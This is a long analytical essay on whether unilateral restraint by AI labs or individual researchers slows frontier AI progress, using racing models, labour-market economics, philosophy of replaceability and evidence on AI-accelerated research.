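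At the far end of this scale, every lab would publish its capability findings immediately, a case Gan works out in the model of three racing labs. The labs then share one frontier, so a lab that does less research slows all of them equally and does not fall behind. If one lab stopped its capability research and the other two kept spending half their compute on it, the model's formulas imply that all three would take about 2.3 months longer than the 18 months of the full race.

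The other labs would also want to slow down, because none could win the prize by hurrying and each would bear all the hazard its research added. Gan finds that they would settle at the pace a common rule would set, which is a surprising but fragile argument for openness.

 

Gan points out that real releases come with a lag, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read the published findings too.

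### Customers, chips and investment

*Leakage* is the part of one party's restraint that is lost because activity moves to others. The term comes from climate economics. When one country taxes carbon, some of its steelmaking moves abroad. The country also buys less coal, so coal gets cheaper and other countries burn more of it. A lab that pauses can lose customers, chips and investment to its rivals in much the same way. (It can lose researchers too.)

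Suppose A's pause gives B 10% more compute for research. Under the square-root rule, B then works about 5% faster and arrives in month 14.3 instead of month 15. A six-month pause by A now delays the field by 2.3 months instead of 3, so leakage removes almost a quarter of the delay.

A 1.5-month pause still delays the field by the full 1.5 months, because A still arrives first. Leakage doesn't change the arrival date until the leader has used up its lead, but it does shorten the lead. After the short pause, A is only 0.8 months ahead, so it has less room for restraint next time.

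Customers could switch to other models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. But a delay in training the next model does not make the current one worse, so customers have a reason to leave only if a rival releases something better before the delayed model is finished. Even then, the rival's extra revenue takes time to become extra research.

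Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but investors might react differently to a longer halt. Leakage would then probably occur mainly through chips, since a lab that cancelled its orders would leave more for everyone else. A lab that pauses research but keeps using its chips to serve customers avoids this.

### Do rivals relax or speed up?

Rivals can undo a lab's restraint even if no customers or chips move to them. The Norwegian economist Michael Hoel analysed this problem for pollution in 1991. If each extra tonne does more harm when the air is already dirty, then a country that cuts its emissions makes it less harmful for others to emit. Suppose two countries emit 4 units each. If one cuts to 2 and the other responds by increasing to 5, the total falls only from 8 to 7, so half the cut is lost.

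Hoel also found that a country that commits to cuts before international negotiations can raise total emissions, because its commitment changes the agreement the countries then reach.

Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian proved a more extreme result in 1986. If two people have 12 each and value private spending and a shared good equally, each gives 4 to the shared good, for a total of 8. If a government then takes 1.5 from each of them and puts the 3 into the shared good, each cuts his gift from 4 to 2.5, and the total is still 8. Economists call this *crowding out*. It is complete only if nobody's tax is larger than the gift he was already making, because nobody can cut a gift below zero.

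A lab that is already going as fast as it can cannot speed up when another lab slows down, so crowding out is mainly a danger among careful labs. For example, a rival that had planned its own safety delay might drop it once Anthropic announced one.

Hoel's effect disappears in Gan's model. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's payoff, so each lab's expected payoff depends on the probability that all of them avoid one. When lab A becomes safer, lab B is more likely to survive and so has more to lose from its own recklessness. This exactly offsets B's temptation to relax. B's response therefore depends only on how A's restraint affects the contest for the commercial prize.

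Gan tests this by holding one of the three labs to a low share of compute for capability research and letting the other two choose their best response. Without restraint, each lab spends 50% of its compute on this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopt the restrained share | Part of the common rule's gain |
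|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The first row uses the share that would be best for all three labs together. A lab that adopts this share alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that would follow if all three adopted it. Most of this reduction comes from the lab's own restraint. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%.

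The rivals slow down because they have less to gain from hurrying. A month's head start is worth 2.5% in a level race but about 2.3% once one lab has practically dropped out, because each of the others then already has an almost even chance of winning.

By Gan's formulas, this response delays the rivals' arrival only from month 18 to about month 20, whereas the common rule delays arrival until month 69. The lone lab achieves 27% of the common rule's safety gain with 4% of its delay, because each lab in the model adds its own share of the hazard. If only the fastest lab mattered, the same response by the rivals would leave the risk at about 71%. In this model, unilateral restraint therefore helps mostly by making one dangerous project more careful, and only slightly by slowing the field.

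Rivals can also respond by speeding up. For a small amount of restraint, starting from a level race, Gan derives a simple condition. Rivals slow down if

prize / *B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

where *N* is the number of labs and *B* is the business that each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five.

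When one lab slows, the others become more likely to win. With three or more labs, this moves each of the others closer to an even chance, where a head start shifts the odds most, so each has a reason to speed up. But each also expects a larger payoff, so any further gain is smaller relative to what it would lose in a catastrophe. This second effect grows with the size of the prize.

Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of 3*B*, which is exactly on the boundary between rivals slowing down and speeding up. The rivals therefore don't respond to slight restraint, and slow down only when the restraint is large. With four labs, slight restraint would slow the rivals only if the prize were worth more than eight times the business that a losing lab keeps. That seems high for a market in which several companies sell similar models, so in practice a little restraint by one lab might well make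 the others hurry. The effect should be small, though. With four labs and a prize of 3*B*, if one drops out completely, the others' gain from arriving a month earlier rises only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

Since labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, leakage would make the results in the table worse.

Crowding out occurs again if a lab uses its pause to do safety research that everyone can use. Suppose this research makes safety research 25% more productive for all three labs. If the racing labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. This response offsets about a quarter of the reduction in risk, but publishing safety research is still well worth doing.

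### Why a six-week delay may cost only three days

Anthropic has taken two measures that affect its own speed. One is the six-week delay in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a model. The other is a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the second measure in full. Amodei would like the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

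Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same organisation's model, so the similarity of their figures is not independent confirmation. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

| Measure | Lifland's median delay | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
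|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | not estimated |
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model (60–90 days in Lifland's estimate) | about 2 months; about 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. It is still strikingly small, and the reason is that a pretraining run is only one step in making a better model. Much of the progress comes from people, and increasingly AI models, trying out ideas in smaller experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

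(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

While a training run is delayed, researchers keep working, and the chips reserved for the run can be used for experiments. After a six-week delay, the run uses better methods than it would have without the delay, so the finished model is late but more capable. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls the accumulated ideas an "algorithmic overhang" and gives this as a reason against rules that delay training.

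A lab can make up more of the lost time if its compute keeps growing. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the lab has 17% more after six weeks. It can then recover some of the time lost even to a complete halt in capability research. By Gan's formulas, a six-week halt at the start of the takeoff period delays the end of that period by only about 15 days. The same halt in the last six weeks delays it by about 39 days, because the lab has little time left to catch up.

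Moving researchers to other work could slow the field more than delaying the run. RogerDearnaley notes that Anthropic has also shifted a significant number of people from capabilities to alignment and safety. If it moved a fifth of its capabilities research labour, Tadepalli's formula implies that software progress would be about 12% slower, a loss of about six weeks of progress over a year.

A waiting period delays progress by more than its own length because it applies to every model. Researchers have to work with older tools, so each successive model is delayed further. But as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström roughly estimates the total delay at 84 days, based on six more generations of models and a 14-day wait for each. He meant this to be generous, since it assumes that Anthropic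 makes no progress during the waits, and he still found the offer hopelessly inadequate.

For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute would cause a delay of about a year.

These delays apply to the whole field only if rivals follow the same rule or stay behind. Häggström's calculation leaves out other labs. The wait of 60 to 90 days is a proposed law for all frontier companies, so its estimates can reasonably be read as the effect of a common rule. Only Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait. If Anthropic leads by a few months and its rivals do not react, it would still be ahead after a delay of 28 to 37 days, and the field would lose about the same amount of time.

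Gould and Bostock estimate that Anthropic would reach superintelligence about 126 days later if it adopted the 60-day wait alone. If it had a three-month lead, the last five weeks of that delay would slow only Anthropic. Häggström objects that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Under the lead rule, though, the extra waiting would delay superintelligence worldwide by about two more months, and Anthropic would no longer be first to reach it. Someone who thinks all the labs are equally dangerous should accept that trade-off, but someone who thinks Anthropic is much safer might not.

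This assumes that Anthropic is ahead. Its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score among public models on Raschka's index on 3 December, but that does not establish which company has the best unreleased model. If a rival is ahead, Anthropic's measures hardly change when the field first reaches a dangerous capability, although they may still make Anthropic's own models safer.

### What a leader could do with a year

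In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan treats a lead over rivals as a limit on how far the leader can slow down. A lab, or the labs of a leading country, can reach each milestone at most 12 months later than at full speed, because otherwise a rival might take over. It must also keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month. Whether it can do both depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

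By the end of the takeoff period, an unprotected model would be about 57 times as dangerous as this ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times. With all of a lab's compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months in Gan's scenario, or 17.2 months in total. The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, so with the extra year the lab has 30. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30). One American lab with a three-month lead would have only 21 months, and the minimum would rise to 82%.

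Gan suggests a policy of "learn then replay". The lab first spends a year putting all its compute into safety research. It then follows its original development path, reaching every milestone exactly a year late. Its compute has quadrupled during that year, so it can match its original pace of capability research with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety.

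In one version, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years' services. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the plan with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of learning, and customers would lose about 4%.

These attractive numbers depend on the rival's timetable staying the same. The model represents the rival only as a date. That deadline would come sooner if the leader's pause sent customers and chips to the rival, and later if the rival relied on copying. The leader would also have to keep doubling its compute every six months during a year in which it released nothing better.

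### When can one lab change the pace?

A lab acting alone can slow the field most when it knows something its rivals do not. If it discovered a training method that nobody else was close to finding, its effective lead would be the time others needed to rediscover the method, which could be much longer than the lead implied by benchmark scores. Keeping the method secret and unused might delay the field by that whole time. But the lab cannot know how close the others are, and labs that use similar chips and methods are likely to have similar ideas.

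Without a secret of this kind, a lab has to be ahead and hold back its research as well as its training runs. The calculation with Gan's formulas suggests that it should also wait to use its lead until the dangerous capability is near, when it can make up less of the lost time and has better models to study. This advice is easy to abuse, because a lab that plans to use its lead later has a reason to race now and can always say that it is too early to slow down.

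A second-placed lab affects the date of first arrival mainly by making a longer pause worthwhile for the leader. In the example with arrivals in months 12, 15 and 18, a firm promise from B to pause whenever A does would double the delay from a six-month pause by A, from three months to six. B would give up nothing unless A paused first.

Even a successful pause by one lab would be short compared with the time people want. Amodei has hoped for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. In Gan's scenario, if all three labs arrived four months later, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%. That is a large benefit, but the remaining risk would still be unacceptable.

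## Does the field slow when researchers leave or refuse the work?

A researcher who thinks AI is moving too fast can resign, or stay and refuse the work that seems most dangerous. Colleagues will often reply that this changes nothing, because someone else will do the work. Unlike a lab that pauses, a researcher who resigns frees up a salary and a share of the lab's computing power, which the lab can give to somebody else.

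*Replacement* means that someone else fills the departed researcher's role, wholly or partly. How fully they fill it depends on the labour market. It also matters whether the researcher leaves AI altogether, joins a rival, starts a new lab or leaves with a group.

### The weapons scientist's excuse

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* examines the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons while agreeing that the research should not happen. The scientist is right that someone else would do it, but Glover observes that a hired killer could offer the same excuse.

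Glover rejects a different excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the village goes just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

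Dividing up the harm does not answer the scientist who will be replaced. Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, showed why in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, floodwater has trapped 100 miners, and it takes four people to raise the lift that can save them. Three are already there and a fourth is on the way. You could take the fourth place, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. You should save the ten, because the miners will live either way. Yet if each rescuer is credited with a quarter of the miners, helping with the lift wrongly comes out ahead, at 25 lives against ten.

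Glover replies to the scientist by pointing to the other effects of the choice. Someone who refuses the job can do useful research instead, may influence colleagues, and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Refusals can also start what he calls a *spiral*, in which each one makes the next more likely. But he admits that these effects may not be enough for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers. According to lecture notes from Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover accepts that an act which truly makes no difference isn't wrong. He also worries about what people would talk themselves into if they all believed this.

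In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) applies the same reasoning to careers. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next-best candidate would save nine, taking the job saves one life a week. Likewise, an engineer who joins an oil company does no extra harm if the replacement would have caused the same emissions, and does some good by being more careful. A safety-minded person could use this argument to justify taking a job in capabilities research.

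The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a chemist called George who opposes chemical weapons. If George turns down a job making them, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill accepts this for George but says many people have no such commitment against the careers open to them. Someone who believes the job could help cause a catastrophe is more likely to have one. MacAskill also concedes that colleagues can change a person's values, which is a danger for anyone who joins a lab intending to make it act more ethically.

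The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill helped to found, once made replaceability one of its main ideas but later gave it less weight. Its main reason, given in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), was that skilled jobs often stay empty when a candidate turns them down, because no suitable substitute is available.

### How many jobs disappear when one person leaves?

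Economists would expect employers to replace some, but not all, of the people who leave a field. Employers have to offer more pay to attract others, which draws some people in but also makes employers settle for fewer staff.

Let *s* be the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when pay rises by 1%. Let *d* be the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which the number of jobs falls when pay rises by 1%. If one worker withdraws, total employment falls by

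*d* / (*s* + *d*)

For example, suppose 100 of a field's 10,000 researchers leave and *d* is 0.5. If *s* is 2, pay has to rise by 0.4% to balance the market. This draws in 80 people and eliminates 20 jobs, so each departure shrinks the field by 0.2 of a worker. If *s* is 0.1, pay has to rise by about 1.7%, which draws in 17 people and eliminates 83 jobs, so each departure shrinks the field by 0.83 of a worker.

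80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* describes how the number of jobs added when one person enters an occupation depends on the occupation. If the skills transfer easily from other work, as in banking, one more person probably adds less than half a job. If a licensing body fixes the number of places, they add none. If employers cannot find enough people who meet their standards, they may add almost a whole job. This last case resembles what Kuhn calls threshold hiring in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, where a firm hires everyone who is good enough. In a comment on Kuhn's essay, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours put the effect in ordinary labour markets at 0.2 to 0.8 of a job. Another commenter, Paul, warned that threshold hiring does not rule out replacement, because firms lower the threshold when people become scarce.

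Frontier labs probably have jobs of both kinds. Many software engineers could do much of the general engineering, so *s* is high for that work. Few people outside the labs have helped carry out one of the largest training runs, and higher pay cannot quickly increase their number.

Measured elasticities of labor supply are of limited help here. The 80,000 Hours article cites an estimate of 1.4 for teachers at a Norwegian school and estimates from 0.1 to 3.8 for nurses, but these all describe the supply of workers to a single employer, which is usually more elastic than the supply to a whole occupation. A lab can fill a vacancy by hiring from a rival, which leaves the rival with a vacancy. A departure may therefore reduce the output of the person's own lab very little, even though the field loses most of a researcher's work.

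Over five or ten years, *s* should rise as high pay attracts physicists, mathematicians and students. But if the takeoff lasts 18 months, as in Gan's baseline, most of those people would arrive too late, and an *s* of 0.1 may be more realistic for experienced staff.

### When the replacement is better or worse

The formula counts jobs and treats everyone who holds one as equally productive. Let *j* be the fraction of a job lost, and *q* the replacement's output as a fraction of the departed person's. The output lost is then

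1 − (1 − *j*) × *q*

| Replacement's output (*q*) | Loss if *j* = 0.2 | Loss if *j* = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.79 |

Losing a star researcher therefore slows the work even in a field with many applicants. The bottom row describes George's situation. If replacement is easy, his refusal backfires when the zealous chemist is over 25% more productive than he is. If replacement is hard, the zealous chemist would have to be six times as productive for it to backfire, so the argument for taking the job is much weaker than it appears in Williams's example.

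Real cases are harder to judge because slower progress isn't necessarily safer. A cautious researcher and an ambitious one might add equally to a model's capabilities, while only the cautious one reports a worrying test result. People who resign over safety are presumably more worried than average, so their departure leaves a less worried staff and can make a lab more reckless even as it slows the work slightly.

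A lab loses some time when a researcher leaves, even if the replacement is just as good. Suppose the post stays empty for four months and the new person takes another six to reach full speed, working at half speed on average during those six months. The lab loses seven months of one person's work. For a lab with 1,000 researchers, that delays progress by about three hours if progress follows Tadepalli's formula, in which research labour has an exponent of 0.55. If nobody ever fills the post, the lab loses about five hours of progress a year.

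The loss is larger when many people leave, for example if a tenth of the researchers at every frontier lab left the field, with *d* again at 0.5 and replacements as good as those who left.

| | Easy to replace (*s* = 2) | Hard to replace (*s* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour lost | 2% | 8.3% |
| Fall in the speed of software progress | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Progress lost over a year | 4 days | 17 days |

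Parfit warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are very high, so even a delay of five hours a year may matter. In Gan's baseline, a one-month delay at one lab raises everyone's chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. A single researcher who left and was never replaced would delay the lab by about seven hours over the 18 months, which would raise that chance by about 0.007 points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that would save more than half a million lives in expectation. The figure depends on an illustrative scenario with a 75% risk, so nobody should take it literally. But a researcher who accepts anything like that scenario cannot dismiss resignation merely because the delay is short.

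A researcher who resigns gives up a large salary for a benefit that everyone shares, so researchers face the same free-rider problem as the labs.

### When scientists die, flee or lose their posts

It is hard to measure replacement by comparing labs that lost people with labs that did not, because people tend to leave labs that are already in trouble. So economists have looked for departures unrelated to the research.

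*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. On average, they were 57 and had published 139 papers. The study compared their coauthors, in 5,267 star-coauthor pairs, with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died. After a star's death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

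Each star had about 47 coauthors in the data. A death therefore reduced the coauthors' combined output by as much as two to four average coauthors produce, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. Output fell more for coauthors who worked on closely related topics, but no more for those whose star had good connections to funders. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that losing the star's ideas hurt coauthors more than losing the star's patronage.

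In a 2019 study with other coauthors, Azoulay looked at what happened to whole subfields after the deaths of 452 stars. The star's collaborators published much less in the subfield afterwards. But other scientists published about 8% more there, and after five years they had made up for the collaborators' decline. Many were newcomers who drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. A subfield may therefore carry on at much the same speed after a star dies, but in a new direction.

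The German economist Fabian Waldinger studied a larger shock. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed more than 1,000 academics, about 15% of the researchers at German universities, because they were Jewish or politically unwelcome. Some departments lost many of their best people, while others lost nobody. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no fall in the output of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs in the affected departments. This is compatible with the findings on the deaths of American stars, since working in the same department as someone is different from writing papers with them.

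The departments themselves did suffer. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments differ), while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. The effect of the bombing faded, but the effect of the dismissals was still visible in 1980. Departments that had lost good scientists struggled to hire others of the same standard, because good scientists attract each other.

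In the third case, researchers joined a field instead of leaving it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about a third settled in the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed largely in isolation and was strong in particular subjects. In a 2012 paper, George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared American mathematicians who worked on those subjects with others who did not. The first group published less after the Soviets arrived, and many moved to lower-ranked universities. Borjas and Doran found no sign that total mathematical output in America had grown much. Universities had few new posts, so the newcomers largely displaced people who were already there.

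Borjas and Doran (2015) then studied the mathematicians who stayed behind. Those who had lost excellent coauthors did worse, but those who had competed with the emigrants on the same topics did better.

### What changes when research needs huge computers

In all these cases, a scientist could do good work with modest equipment, or with a grant that many people could win. Frontier AI research needs enormous amounts of compute, which changes the lessons in several ways.

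Waldinger's finding that people matter more than buildings is the one least likely to carry over to frontier AI. In his study, losing a tenth of the people did four times as much damage as losing a tenth of the buildings. In Tadepalli's formula, losing a tenth of the researchers slows progress by 5.6%, and losing a tenth of the research compute slows it by 4.6%. The formula's exponents are assumptions, but people who work at frontier labs would not treat chips as a minor input. When researchers leave, the chips stay, so each remaining researcher can run more experiments.

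The outsiders who revived a subfield after its star scientist died had their own laboratories, but an academic with a promising idea for training large models usually can't test it at full scale without joining a company. The replacement for a departed AI researcher is therefore more likely to be a colleague who was waiting for compute. That colleague can start at once, so an average departure may slow a lab's research even less than it would slow a university's.

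Scarce compute could also limit AI research the way scarce university posts limited American mathematicians. If a lab can run only a certain number of large experiments, a researcher's departure mostly changes whose experiments the lab runs. But labs have been buying chips very quickly, so this limit keeps rising.

Star AI researchers may be harder to replace than the studies suggest. Life scientists publish most of their discoveries, whereas AI labs keep many of their methods private, and some of the knowledge exists only in people's heads. If the few people who understand a method leave the field together, their lab may have to rediscover it, and if they join a rival instead, they take the knowledge with them.

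### Joining a rival or founding a new lab

Most researchers who leave a frontier lab stay in the field. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer The New York Times reported that Meta had agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years.

A company might make offers on this scale even if someone else could do the job almost as well, because a large compute budget makes small differences between researchers valuable. If a lab spends $50 billion a year on compute, a researcher who can make that compute 0.2% more effective than the next-best candidate could is worth an extra $100 million a year. The offers still suggest that experienced researchers are in short supply, since a company that could find equally good people elsewhere would not pay so much to take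 them from a competitor.

When a researcher moves between labs, the total number of researchers stays the same, and the field can speed up. In Tadepalli's formula, an extra researcher adds more at a lab with more compute per person. If two labs have the same compute but one has 1,000 researchers and the other 500, someone who moves to the smaller lab adds about 37% more there than the larger lab loses. The researcher also brings knowledge of what worked and what failed, and the old lab keeps that knowledge too.

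If the leading lab loses researchers, its lead shrinks and it has less room to pause. But researchers may move to a lab because they think it is safer, and such moves penalize reckless labs. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned, publicly criticized the company's priorities, and joined Anthropic. If researchers will accept lower pay at a lab they consider responsible, its rivals have a reason to copy it. MacAskill describes the same effect in morally controversial careers, which often pay more because fewer people want them.

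SignalFire's figures do not show why people moved. Anthropic was growing fast in those years, and shares in a smaller company can gain more value, so many people may have moved for reasons that had little to do with safety.

Researchers who leave to found a lab bring investors and chips into the field as well as their own work. Anthropic is the main example. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, and they started the company in 2021. OpenAI replaced them and released ChatGPT less than two years after they left, while Anthropic grew into a rival at the frontier.

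Someone who leaves a lab because it is going too fast, and then raises billions to compete with it, has almost certainly added to the total effort, so this plainly failed to slow the field. Whether it made the world safer depends on whether the safer-hands argument holds and on how much a new competitor speeds up the others.

Researchers who leave to start new labs can also go back to established ones. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 with many former colleagues. One of its cofounders, Andrew Tulloch, moved to Meta that October, and two others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI in January 2026. Researchers who leave one lab can still be hired by others unless they leave the field for good.

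### Leaving together

In Tadepalli's formula, progress slows roughly in proportion to the share of a lab's researchers who leave, so leaving as a large group adds little extra effect. If 1% leave, progress slows by 0.55%, and if 30% leave, it slows by about 18%, slightly more than 30 times as much. Leaving together has other advantages. A lab can replace ten experienced people by hiring from its rivals, but it would struggle to find 300. People who leave together also take knowledge that their colleagues could otherwise have preserved. Most importantly, a group can bargain, because managers may change course to prevent a loss they could not repair.

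The clearest demonstration of employees' leverage came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. Altman was back in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The signatories risked unusually little by making the threat. Microsoft had promised them all jobs, and it had the chips and the legal rights to continue much of the work. Nearly everyone was signing, so nobody would have to leave alone. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned sale of shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. Researchers who threatened to leave AI altogether would have none of these advantages.

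The episode also shows how staff could keep a lab from slowing down. If a board ordered a long pause, ambitious researchers could threaten to join a faster rival, and the board would have to take the threat seriously. A rule that bound every lab would weaken this threat, because researchers would have no faster rival to join.

Staff who want restraint face a stag hunt. Suppose 300 researchers would each resign if the other 299 did, but not alone. They could sign a promise to resign that takes effect only when it has 300 names, so nobody would give up anything before the other 299 had committed to leave. The promise would still be hard to enforce, since a lab could offer the most valuable signatories a lot of money to stay. Signing a public letter, like the employees' letter of July 2026, is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so it is weaker evidence of what people would do.

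Employees who refuse a particular project can get their company to drop it, even if few of them resign. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen people resigned, and Google decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies.

Secretly slowing the work is a poor substitute for openly refusing it. Glover considers a weapons scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as possible without being dismissed. This would delay the research, but it requires constant deception, and Glover doubts that people can confine such a habit to one part of their lives. MacAskill views the idea more favourably, citing Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his wartime factories inefficiently. In an AI lab, secret sabotage could also corrupt the safety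 tests that everyone relies on. Open refusal avoids these problems and alerts managers that something is wrong.

### What happens when AI does the research?

All these calculations assume that people do most of the research, which is becoming less true. The non-profit METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

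The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and is only 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the rate of progress takes roughly ten times as much research labour. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress has to become perhaps two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra reaches the tenfold estimate by also allowing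 for new ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55 for labour, the range of four to nine times would become about 3.5 to 7.4.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold *serial labour acceleration* as AI help worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, which is different from having four times as many employees. Ten people working side by side usually achieve less than one person working ten times as fast, because they have to coordinate and wait for each other's results. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have matched Anthropic's speed-up.

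How AI affects the leverage of human staff depends on how its work combines with theirs. Suppose AI gives a lab of 1,000 researchers ten times the research labour it would otherwise have, and 100 of the researchers leave.

If 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers leave and AI makes each person ten times as productive, the lab loses a tenth of its labour and progress slows by 5.6%, as it would have without AI. But if the AI systems work independently and do the work of 9,000 additional researchers, the lab loses only 1% of its labour and progress slows by about 0.55%, which leaves the human staff with about a tenth of their former leverage.

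The first description is probably closer to the situation in late 2026, when people still choose most of the projects and supervise the AI systems that carry them out. Even so, departures would not slow a lab to its speed before AI. If half of the 1,000 researchers left, the rest would still provide five times as much research labour as the full staff did without AI.

The second description could fit soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A straight extrapolation can easily be wrong, but Mowshowitz also notes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and a shortage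 of human judgement would have been such a bottleneck.

Before that point, leverage may become concentrated in fewer people. Suppose AI takes over everything except the choice of experiments, and 100 of the 1,000 researchers make those choices. Losing ten of them could then slow the field as much as losing 100 researchers did before, while the other 900 could all leave with little effect. The labs' very large offers to a few researchers fit this pattern, although the offers began before AI did much of the research.

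Tadepalli disputes METR's 80% figure. Labs whose researchers become more productive have a strong reason to give them more compute, and once he counts the growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He concludes that this favours rules restricting research compute. Those rules would also limit AI systems that do research, since they run on the same chips and, unlike human researchers, cannot resign.

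A leading lab does better to save its pause until the dangerous capability is near, but if human researchers wait that long to leave or refuse work, the lab may no longer need them. Similarly, Anthropic's transfer of people from capabilities to safety work slows capabilities research less as AI takes over that research. The transferred staff can still contribute to safety research if people remain useful there for longer.

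## Does one lab's restraint lead others to follow?

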